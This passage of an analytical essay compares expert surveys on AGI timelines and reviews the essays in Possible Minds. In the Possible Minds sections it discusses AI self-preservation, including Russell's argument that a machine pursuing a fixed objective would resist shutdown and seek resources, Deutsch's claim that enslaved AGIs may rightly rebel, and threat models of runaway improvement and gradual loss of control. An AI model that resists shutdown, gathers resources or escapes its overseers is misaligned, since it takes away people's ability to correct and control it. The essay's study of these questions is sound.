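Averaging forecasters' dates can give a much later date than averaging their probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 10 years, and another gives it the same chance within 190 years. The average of their dates is 100 years away. Suppose also that each thinks AGI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving every year. After 32 years, the first would put the probability that AGI exists at 89 percent and the second at 11 percent, which average to 50 percent. By the hundredth year, the average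 would be 65 percent. The average probability reaches 50 percent so early because the first forecaster is almost certain long before the second's date, while the second still allows some chance of early arrival.

Applying the same assumption to Ford's 18 guesses gives a group date of about 2078, 21 years before their mean. That figure is only an illustration, because Ford collected a single date from each person. Of two people who both say 2068, one might think AGI impossible before 2060 while the other thinks it could arrive at any time.

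### Ford's claim about other surveys

Ford noted that his poll's average was "quite pessimistic" compared with other surveys, most of which he said clustered between 2040 and 2050. Only one of the 18 guesses he collected, 2040, falls within that range. He warned that most of the other surveys had many more participants, and that some may have included people from outside the field. He referred readers to the website of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that collects forecasts about AI.

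The best-known survey that fits his description is partly the work of Nick Bostrom, one of his interviewees. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a questionnaire sent out in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they thought would put people off, and asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of HLMI, assuming no major disruption to science.

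Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of them were sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. The second had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The third was the Greek association for AI, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 answered, or 31 percent. The response rate was 65 percent in the AGI group but only 10 percent among the Greek researchers, so the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. That group's median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, the same as the combined median. The median was 2048 for the philosophy conference group and 2050 for each of the other two.

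The means were much later, ranging from 2072 for the most-cited authors to 2097 for the Greek association, with a combined mean of 2081. People could choose any year up to 5000, and a few distant choices made the means much later. The true means would be later still, because Müller and Bostrom left out the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50 percent question.

Ford therefore compared his own mean with other people's medians. His panel's mean was only 18 years later than that of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and almost the same as the Greek association's. But its median was 53 years later than that of all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and 43 years later than that of the most-cited authors among them. The medians are the better guide because one extreme answer can't move them far. The typical member of Ford's panel gave a much later date than the typical respondent to the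 earlier survey, where most people chose fairly early dates and a minority chose distant ones.

Müller and Bostrom also worried about the people who had not replied. They personally emailed 28 of them, from two of the groups, and urged them to respond, but only three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did, but three replies are far too few to support any conclusion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, let them quote his refusal. He called the questionnaire biased and thought all talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

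AI Impacts, the website that Ford cited, has a small error on its page *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. It gives the median for the most-cited authors as 2040, but the survey paper gives 2050. All three dates in that row match the combined group's, so someone probably copied the wrong line. The error makes the group most like Ford's panel look ten years more optimistic than it was.

Müller and Bostrom also collected older polls, two of which support Ford. At a 2009 AGI conference, 21 people gave 2040 as the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of passing a Turing test, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. At a 2011 conference in Oxford, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. But people who attend such meetings usually already believe that AGI is worth working on or worrying about.

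Other polls produced quite different answers. In 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the conference that founded AI as a field. The organisers asked 123 of them when, at the earliest, machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said never. In a poll published in 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. The most common answer was "more than 50 years."

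### The survey of 2016

The largest survey available to Ford also fell outside his range. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from two leading 2015 machine learning conferences. They offered payment and left the subject out of their email so that people with strong opinions about AGI would be no more likely than others to respond. They received 352 responses, or 21 percent.

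"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring machines to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers asked each person for three points on a probability curve, such as the years in which the probability of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They then fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves to produce a group forecast, which Ford's data cannot supply. The average probability reached 10 percent after nine years and 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061.

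Katja Grace, who led that survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. AI Impacts had collaborated on it. Ford's claim was right about several small surveys, held between 2009 and 2013 and mostly among people with a special interest in AGI, but wrong about the largest and most careful one.

Grace and her colleagues also found that small changes to a question could move the answer by decades. They asked some respondents when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. This seems nearly the same as HLMI, since a job is made up of tasks. Yet respondents put the 50 percent date 122 years away, in the late 2130s. Ford's mean of 2099 is roughly midway between that date and the one for HLMI.

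Changing the form of the question had a smaller effect. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI had a given probability of existing, while others gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 25 or 50 years. Those who named years gave earlier forecasts, although the two forms would produce the same forecasts if people answered from one consistent set of beliefs. Grace and her colleagues found no good evidence about which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

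The biggest difference between groups was geographical. The 50 percent date was 30 years away for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for those who took it in North America. Neither a researcher's citation count nor the number of years since they started a PhD predicted their answer.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, the year of Ford's interviews. The median respondent thought that machines could already do about a fifth of the tasks people are paid for. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do 90 percent of those tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99 percent within 50 years (by 2068). A person who expected steady progress could defend either year as the date of AGI, depending on whether they thought the last tenth of human work was essential. Here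 too the answers varied with the audience, as people at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the general conferences and were less uncertain about them.

### Surveys since 2018

The results of the large surveys changed very little for several years after Ford's book. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 296 conference researchers in 2019, including some who had taken part in 2016. They reported no significant difference from the 2016 results, although respondents expected many individual milestones sooner. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the team reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so the two surveys are difficult to compare.

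AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions almost unchanged in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both rounds. The 738 researchers who responded in 2022 gave a 50 percent date of 2060, only one year earlier than in 2016. The 2,778 who responded in 2023 gave 2047. AI Impacts had by then widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

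The date for automating all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but it was still about 70 years later than the date for HLMI. The researchers could not fully explain the gap. Unlike those asked about HLMI, people asked about occupations first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made the remaining difficulties seem more real.

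Grace and her colleagues tried a third approach in 2023. They asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and projected that rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, whereas the other two approaches, used on the same profession in the same month, gave 24 and 93 years. Answers also still depended on whether researchers named years or probabilities. Those who named the year when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the probabilities named by others implied 34 years.

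AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50 percent date for HLMI had moved earlier again, to 2042. The date for automating all occupations was 2098, almost exactly Ford's mean. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a 10 percent response rate. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its participants.

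In a more recent survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting other events. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a very good professional, one at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

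The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The experts' overall 50 percent date is later than 2050, because the 2050 figure leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel will not agree this century. The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, since 80 percent of 62.5 is 50. That happens between 2050 and 2065, probably in the later 2050s. This estimate is approximate because the published medians may come from different people.

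| Survey | Year of answers | People who answered | Target | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 (median); 2081 (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Ford | 2018 | 18 | AGI, loosely defined | 2093 (median); 2099 (mean) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees of three conferences | 99 percent of paid tasks | 2068 |
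| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Expert panel | Non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an online poll of 103 AI researchers, held by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, about 22 percent said that AGI already existed. AGI was defined as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample was small, but the result shows that a definition requiring a wide range of tasks is much easier to meet than one requiring every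 task.

### Why Ford's panel gave later dates

Ford's later dates could be due to luck, since he collected only 18 guesses. Half of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors who gave a year expected HLMI by about 2050. If Ford had drawn his guesses at random from a group like that, each would have had about an even chance of falling after 2050, and 14 or more would have done so only about 1.5 percent of the time. Fourteen of his guesses were that late, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. This argument is weaker because five people declined to give a year. If all five privately expected AGI before 2050, the count would be 14 out of 23, and 14 or more would come up about 20 percent of the time.

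The form of Ford's question doesn't explain the difference. He gave people a probability and asked for a year, and that form produced earlier dates in every round of the AI Impacts surveys.

As written, Ford's definition should also have led to earlier dates. A machine with the general reasoning ability of a human might still be worse than a good surgeon or more expensive than a shop assistant, and so fall well short of the 2016 survey's definition of HLMI. But Ford's interviewees may have imagined something more demanding than his words required, as Brooks did when he included full awareness. The 2016 definition concerned only the quality and cost of a machine's work, so respondents did not have to consider whether it was conscious.

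Ford's interview format may also have led to later dates. He talked to his interviewees at length about their research and the obstacles that remained. People who have just listed unsolved problems may give a later date, as respondents seemed to do when AI Impacts had them think about particular jobs first. Müller and Bostrom's survey offers some evidence against this explanation. They deliberately asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI before they asked about dates, and their respondents still gave early ones. But the comparison isn't close, because choosing approaches from a list takes much less thought than explaining to an interviewer why none of them is sufficient.

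The remaining explanation is Ford's choice of interviewees. Fame alone doesn't seem to be enough. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median of 2050, and neither citations nor seniority made a difference in the 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues. Geography is more promising. People in the 2016 survey with a first degree from North America put the 50 percent date 74 years away, close to the median wait of 75 years in Ford's poll. Nineteen of his 23 interviewees worked in the United States. But more than half of those 19 were born in other countries, and some may have earned their first degrees there, so the close match may be a coincidence.

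## The essays in Possible Minds

*Possible Minds* discusses at length whether AI is dangerous but says little about when AGI might arrive, whereas Ford's poll gave dates with few reasons. Rodney Brooks and Daniel Dennett feared what people would do with machines far less capable than AGI, while the psychologist Steven Pinker thought most of the alarm was a mistake. Brockman's publisher oversimplified these positions by advertising the collection as a collision between two groups, with Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark deeply concerned about AI and the other three holding "a very different view".

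### A purpose put into a machine

Russell took the title of his essay, "The Purpose Put Into the Machine", from a sentence that Wiener published in 1960. Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with "had better be quite sure" that it has the purpose they really desire. Russell compared the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. He had already used Wiener's sentence in a Time article, *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*.

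Russell's argument starts from the way engineers normally work, which is to give a machine an objective and design it to achieve that objective as fully as possible. They can state the objective completely in a board game, where only winning counts, but in the real world they will leave out things that people care about. A more capable machine will find more ways to pursue the objective at the expense of whatever they left out. It will also do better at almost any objective if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Russell therefore expected a very capable machine to resist interference even if its designers had never given it the goal of surviving, and wrote in his essay that its motivation to preserve itself "may be insuperable". He later restated the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he expected such a machine to take these steps before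 anyone tried to stop it.

The argument depends on a machine that pursues one fixed objective in the real world and has enough knowledge and freedom of action to get round the people in charge of it. No system in 2018 fitted that description. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or malicious, or want power for its own sake.

Russell thought engineers could change the fixed objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. This might help because an uncertain machine can expect to do better by letting people stop it. Suppose a household robot thinks its plan is 80 percent likely to be worth 10 points to its owner and 20 percent likely to be worth −20. Going ahead without asking is worth 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If the robot lets her stop the plan when it is bad, the average rises to 8, because she prevents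 the losses. A robot that is certain of its plan expects no gain from letting her stop it. The benefit depends on the owner knowing better than the robot whether the plan is good, and on the robot understanding what her choices reveal.

Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine intelligence at Princeton, addressed that last difficulty. In the sentence that represents his essay in Brockman's table of contents, he says that machines need good models of human behaviour to infer what people want. Without such a model, a machine that watched a beginner lose at chess might conclude that she was trying to lose. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued that the formal definition of the AI problem has to include people, because a machine in the real world has to reason about them. Both problems can arise without superintelligence, as they do in a self-driving car that misjudges pedestrians.

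Tallinn made the starkest claim in the book when he warned that progress in AI "can precipitate" a runaway process that "will likely kill everyone". "Can" means only that a runaway process is possible, and "likely" describes what would follow if one began. The overall probability of extinction is the product of these two probabilities, and Tallinn's sentence gives a figure for neither. For example, if a runaway process had a 60 percent chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 6 percent if the process had a 10 percent chance of starting, and 54 percent if it had a 90 percent chance.

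In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn argued that an unaligned AI is probably easier to build than an aligned one, so a civilisation only just clever enough to build AI will probably build the unaligned kind. He wanted humanity to widen its margin of error before trying to build AI.

Tegmark's position was easier to accept. He wrote that people should analyse what could go wrong with AI to ensure that it goes right. In the manuscript posted by Epstein Exposed, he urged people not to drift "like a rudderless ship" towards their own obsolescence. Even someone who thinks disaster is unlikely can agree with him, because a small risk to everyone justifies some research.

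### Pinker's objections, premise by premise

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker wrote that several other contributors had amplified Wiener's "dire worries", without naming them. He didn't doubt that machines could be intelligent or have purposes. He credited Wiener with explaining purpose in mechanical terms, as a process that compares the state of the world with a goal and acts to reduce the difference.

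Pinker argued that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and said the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate their rivals because natural selection is competitive, and a machine with a different origin need not share that desire. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to want power just because it becomes intelligent, but not to Russell, whose machine seeks power only as a means to the goal people gave it. By Pinker's definition, a more intelligent machine is better at finding means, and one of them might be to disable its off switch.

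He also denied that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have without limit. He called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge to do one particular thing, and wondered whether the idea of AGI was coherent. He argued that a real system would have to learn about the world one subject at a time, no faster than events unfold. This is a serious problem for Tallinn's runaway process, because a machine that designs its own successor may think very quickly but still has to wait for factories to make chips and for experiments to finish.

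The difficulty is smaller where a computer can generate its own experience. The psychologist Alison Gopnik mentions in *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, an extract from her essay published in Smithsonian magazine, that AlphaZero played hundreds of millions of games against itself. The speed of a runaway process therefore depends on how much AI research resembles Go and how much it resembles laboratory biology, a question Pinker didn't discuss. Russell's argument doesn't require a runaway process, since people could also lose control of a machine that improved slowly.

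Pinker pointed out that existing systems were "nowhere near" general intelligence. They needed enormous training sets, a precise measure of success and an unchanging environment, and none had tried to enslave its programmers. This fairly described the systems of 2018, but Russell and Tallinn were writing about future machines. The existing systems could hardly have tried to enslave their programmers, since they had no plans and knew nothing about them.

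Pinker wrote that even a hostile superintelligence would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because its victims would have to provide its processors, power supplies and robots. He advised against building an all-powerful computer that nobody could switch off. But people might give a machine all these resources for ordinary commercial reasons before anyone saw it as a threat. Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, described how people come to depend on a new power. They give up something small to gain it and soon cannot manage without it, so that "options become obligatory". He compared this to primates, which he said took to a diet made up largely of fruit and lost the ability to make their own vitamin C.

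Pinker called the fear that an AI would misread its purpose "self-refuting". The standard examples he listed include a machine that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and one that turns the universe into paper clips because it was told to make them. He said such stories make two absurd assumptions. The first is that humans would be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI would be clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people had meant.

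The claim about the AI conflicts with Pinker's own point that being smart is different from wanting something. A machine could understand that nobody wanted a flood and still have no goal except the water level. Pinker anticipated this objection and defined intelligence as the ability to choose the best action among conflicting goals. But a machine can weigh the water level against people's lives only if both are among its goals, and Russell expected designers to leave some goals out. Pinker would be right about a machine whose goal was to do what people meant, because greater intelligence would then make it safer, but the alignment problem is how to build that machine.

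Pinker's claim about humans is harder to dismiss. He thought it absurd to suppose that societies that had made technology so much safer would one day give untested machines control of the physical world. Engineers develop technologies in stages, test them and adjust them. Pinker reported that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

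This record is good evidence that rich societies learn from accidents, but they did so by counting the deaths and changing the designs. That method works when accidents are frequent and most people survive them, whereas Tallinn was describing an accident with no survivors. Pinker's safety culture could still prevent it if weaker machines failed in similar ways first and engineers took the warning, but it would help less if machines began to cause trouble only once they were strong. It is also not absurd that clever people would build a machine they cannot control, if building it is easier than aligning it. Pinker therefore had a strong case against a sudden takeover by a power-hungry machine and a much weaker one against a gradual loss of control.

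Pinker had the same confidence in institutions when he wrote about surveillance. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had told Pinker's graduate school class not to work on speech recognition, because he could think of no use for it except government spying. Pinker argued in his essay that differences in freedom of thought come almost entirely from norms and laws. As evidence, he wrote that European states jailed or guillotined Enlightenment thinkers when people still wrote with quill pens, while American comedians mocked their president every night in the age of the internet. He added that the Western countries with the most advanced technology also scored highest for democracy, and that "backward strongman states" scored lowest.

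This comparison leaves out the case that matters most, an authoritarian state with advanced technology. Pinker treated the extreme form of that combination as hypothetical. A reviewer in the magazine of the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants complained that Possible Minds left out both the AI work of companies such as Tencent and Alibaba and the national AI plan that China had announced in 2017. China would have been a much better test of Pinker's claim than the countries he chose.

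### Deutsch on AGIs as people

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, also rejected the idea of a robot apocalypse, but his reasons are incompatible with Pinker's. Deutsch, a quantum physicist at Oxford, agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that all new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and then criticising them. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for. Deutsch wrote that statistical methods can choose between existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. He concluded that anything that can think must think in fundamentally the same way as humans, and that AGIs would therefore be people.

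Deutsch used chess to explain the difference between AI and AGI. From any position, the game can continue in a finite but enormous number of ways. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers had improved chess programs by confining the search ever more narrowly to continuations likely to lead to a win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it might decide halfway through that an interesting move was better than a winning one, or invent another game. Programmers had succeeded in AI by designing programs so that they could not have such ideas. Deutsch therefore predicted that the usual technique of setting a measurable objective and training a program to meet it would never produce AGI.

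Pinker was reassured by the idea that a machine's goals come from outside its intelligence, because people can then choose harmless ones. Deutsch thought that an AGI would create and revise its own goals, and that forcing goals on it would be slavery. He thought enslaved AGIs would have a moral right to rebel, and that some would. He proposed giving AGIs full human rights and raising them as members of an open society, though he expected some to become criminals, as some humans do. Pinker also had doubts about whether AGI makes sense as an idea, while Deutsch held that it must be possible because a universal computer can carry out any computation, including whatever a brain does. Walker later asked Deutsch to defend this claim with Pinker present, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*.

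Deutsch used the same principle to argue that AGIs could not outclass people as people outclass insects. He reasoned that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both. But the principle concerns what a computer can work out eventually, and in a conflict the time it takes also matters. Someone with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of a chess program, but would run out of time in a timed game. Deutsch's argument depends on people getting their mental upgrades at about the same time as the AGIs, and he gave no evidence that they would.

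Deutsch also had an answer to the paper-clip story. He thought that forcing a mind into a single obsession damages its creativity, so that it cannot overcome unforeseen problems. As evidence, he pointed to early humans, who had the brains for innovation yet made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He thought their cultures trained children so harshly to conform that the adults could not consider a new idea. If so, diverting creativity to a fixed purpose had led to stagnation, and an AGI project that went wrong might do the same.

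This is one case, and its explanation is a guess about people who left no written records. The chess programs are evidence against Deutsch on this point, since programmers made them much stronger at chess by narrowing what they could consider. A machine might be unable to invent a scientific theory and still be good enough at finance or breaking into computers to do enormous damage. Russell's argument would still apply to such a machine, even though Deutsch would not have called it an AGI.

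### Dennett's tools

Dennett agreed with Deutsch that AGI was possible in principle and could be as autonomous as any person, but he thought nobody should build it. One reason was that a digital agent would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Dennett had once asked his students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He doubted that any penalty would work. Prison would hardly be a punishment for a machine, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. He asked readers to imagine how human morality would change if people could make weekly backups of themselves. Someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be back on Sunday morning with no memory of the fall.

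Deutsch quoted this passage in his own essay and disagreed with it. He argued that an AGI that made a running copy of itself would have to share its hardware and other possessions with the copy, leaving less for itself, and that courts could fine an AGI to reduce its access to physical resources. He also thought that most people keep promises because they are moral agents, not mainly because they fear punishment. His point about running copies is sound, but Dennett's bridge diver needs only a stored backup, which uses no processor and very little property. Deutsch compared this kind of backup to a gangster's underlings, who commit the crimes and take the blame, and pointed out that the law already had ways of dealing with gangsters.

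In the near term, Dennett most feared that people would mistake ordinary AI for AGI. Existing systems extracted patterns from whatever humans had produced, including their worst habits, and could not reflect on their own goals. Yet designers gave them friendly voices and humanlike manners, and even very intelligent people fell for simple tricks. Dennett wanted the public to condemn these touches as false advertising. He also proposed licensing the people who operated powerful systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. In his reversal of the Turing test, the human judge would be the one tested, and would have to find the system's weaknesses to get a licence. He admitted that training for this test had an ugly side, because it would teach people to withhold sympathy from something that behaved like a person.

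He also expected AI to produce forged recordings that almost nobody could detect, and to make photographic evidence worthless. He imagined courts going back to film in tamper-proof cameras. *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, replied that this would remain imaginary and that the worry was an old one, since people had once said that the camera cannot lie and had often been wrong. The age of the worry doesn't answer Dennett's point that forgery was becoming easy and that it takes much less to destroy a reputation for honesty than to protect one.

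Dennett wrote as if the choice lay between a tool and a conscious agent with feelings and rights. The dangerous machine in Russell's essay has an objective and can plan, but it may have no feelings, so advice to avoid building conscious agents would not rule it out. Dennett did say that it was important to keep machines from becoming agents of any kind, and that this "will take some doing". His licences and penalties would make operators more careful, but they would not stop a company from selling a tool that made its own plans if customers wanted one.

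### Companies, states and existing software

Brooks and Danny Hillis, an inventor and computer designer, write mainly about customers and companies. Brooks's complaint about the mess existing software had made doesn't contradict Tallinn, since software can violate people's privacy today whatever happens with AGI later. But Brooks and Tallinn were competing for the same readers' attention, and Brooks, who gave Ford 2200 as his estimate for AGI, had a good reason to put present harms first.

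Hillis argued that nation states and corporations were already superintelligences. They combine many people and machines, and their goals do not always match the interests of the people who created them. He noted that companies such as Google, Amazon, Baidu and Facebook controlled the most powerful AI. In a passage quoted in the Hong Kong review of the book, he predicted that their machines would serve the corporations' goals and become "more powerful and autonomous than nation-states".

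This comparison supports both sides of the argument about control. A company that pollutes a river in pursuit of profit is a familiar example of Russell's badly specified objective, and its managers may resist attempts to close it. But societies have also restrained companies with taxes, inspections and lawsuits, as Pinker would have expected. The comparison is weakest where a company depends on its staff, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. A company that replaced them with software would lose that check.

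### What the machines of 2018 could not do

Judea Pearl complained that deep learning is opaque. It usually gives the right results, he wrote, but when it fails "you don't have a clue" what went wrong or what to fix. This is a problem for Pinker's reliance on testing. Tests can show engineers that a system fails, but they also need to know why before they can be confident of a repair. The historian George Dyson was more pessimistic, and proposed as a law that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. If this conjecture is right, intelligent systems will always be opaque.

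Pearl also thought that learning from data alone had limits. Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that systems without a model of reality cannot reason about interventions, or about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, storms often follow a low barometer reading, so the probability of a storm given a low reading, P(storm | low), is high. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the probability of a storm does not change. Pearl writes this probability as P(storm | do(low)), where "do" marks an action. The two quantities differ because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Records of readings and storms would look the same if the needle caused the storms, so a system that had learned only from those records could not predict what pushing the needle would do.

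Pearl concluded that such systems could not be the basis of AGI. The barometer argument is sound for a system that only observes, but a system that can move the needle itself gets the evidence that an observer lacks. Several of Ford's interviewees wanted to build machines that learned by acting.

Smithsonian magazine's extract from Gopnik's essay compares machines with young children, whom she studied at Berkeley. She describes two ways of learning. A bottom-up system finds patterns in many examples. A spam filter of this kind might learn from millions of labelled messages that spam often mentions Nigeria and a million dollars. A top-down system starts with a model of how the messages came about. Gopnik had received an email offering to publish her work in a journal of clinical biology. It had none of the usual signs of spam, but she recognised the trick from this single example because she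 knew that some journals charge their authors and that she did nothing like clinical biology.

Researchers had built machines of both kinds. Brenden Lake of New York University and his colleagues gave a program a general model of how people draw characters, stroke by stroke, and it learned unfamiliar characters much better than a deep learning program given the same data. But engineers had to build a lot of knowledge into a top-down system and had no efficient way to choose which of countless hypotheses it should test.

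Children seem to combine the two methods. In Gopnik's laboratory, they played with a "blicket detector", a box that lit up and played music when they put certain objects on it. They might see that two red blocks made it work but a green and a yellow block together did not. Even eighteen-month-olds realised that the objects had to match, and then chose two of the same shape. Older children also invented ideas that no adult would consider. Gopnik's grandson suggested that a grown-up could become a child again by giving up vegetables, since vegetables make children grow. She wrote that scientists had "almost no idea" how this kind of creativity was possible.

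Gopnik concluded that there was little basis for either the apocalyptic or the utopian view of AI, and that the best systems could not compete with an average four-year-old until researchers solved the basic problem of learning. Her experiments are good evidence about children and about what machine learning lacked in 2018, but not about how long the gap would last. A machine also doesn't need a child's abilities to be dangerous, as she recognised when she wrote that people should be scared of AI in weapons.

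The physicist Frank Wilczek thought that natural intelligence had substantial advantages over artificial intelligence but that these appeared temporary, while the advantages of artificial intelligence appeared permanent. He could therefore agree with Gopnik about everything children did better than AI in 2018 and still expect a very different future.

### Wiener's influence and the remaining essays

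Seth Lloyd thought that Wiener went wrong when he extended cybernetics to human beings. David Kaiser, a historian of physics, found many of Wiener's arguments closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first, because Wiener had not fully accepted Claude Shannon's idea of information as bits without meaning. The historian Peter Galison examined legal and ethical questions about algorithms. The curator Hans Ulrich Obrist and the art historian Caroline Jones described artists who doubted the promises of AI or explored behaviour that it could not reproduce.

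Other contributors were mostly interested in how people and machines would live together. The geneticist George Church wanted rights for all sentient beings, human or not. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought fears about AI reflected a belief that intelligence makes humans special. Alex Pentland of MIT asked how to build a culture of humans and machines that still felt human. Neil Gershenfeld predicted that machines that think and machines that make things would merge. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, compared how AI systems and living things get stuck on mediocre solutions. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram expected humans to become immortal, in biological or digital form.

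Dennett and Pinker also drew opposite conclusions from the same idea of Wiener's. Dennett quoted Wiener's remark that the machines were "helpless by themselves" but that a group of people might use them to control everyone else, and he took this as a reason for new laws. Pinker ended with a very similar line, that the danger comes "from what man makes of it", but saw it as a reason to trust the laws that open societies already had. Pinker also thought that Wiener's book was inconsistent. He reasoned that if an open society can correct its mistakes through feedback, as Wiener believed, it should be able to control its technology, and Wiener had less reason for dread than he supposed.

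The connection to Wiener probably made Possible Minds more political and less technical. He wrote in 1950 about propaganda, fascism and the arms race, before there were deep learning systems to describe. Contributors who started from him tended to ask who would control the machines and for what purpose. Wiener also supplied the stories of genies and fatal wishes that recur in the argument about control. These stories make the problem easy to grasp, but they may have made it look sillier than it was, since Pinker's charge that such fears are self-refuting works best against a genie that misunderstands a wish. Wiener's influence was also limited. Deutsch never mentions him, and Russell's key quotation comes from an article Wiener published ten years after the book Brockman had asked people to read.

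### What the critics thought

Most of the published praise comes from quotations on Brockman's web page for the book, which was unlikely to include unfavourable remarks. Kirkus Reviews said that readers would find no better introduction to the subject. Publishers Weekly found that the contributors agreed that the main question was what dangers AI might present to humankind, but disagreed about the answers. That is true of Russell, Pinker and Dennett, but Gopnik and Pearl were more interested in how learning works, and Kaiser in the history of an idea. A critic quoted on Brockman's website thought the mix of experts "more eclectic" than Ford's.

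The Hong Kong review of Brockman's collection was more critical and called its perspective "overwhelmingly American". The complaint is mostly fair. Hillis's list of companies, which the review quotes, includes the Chinese company Baidu, but the list doesn't describe Chinese research.

### Dates and probabilities in the essays

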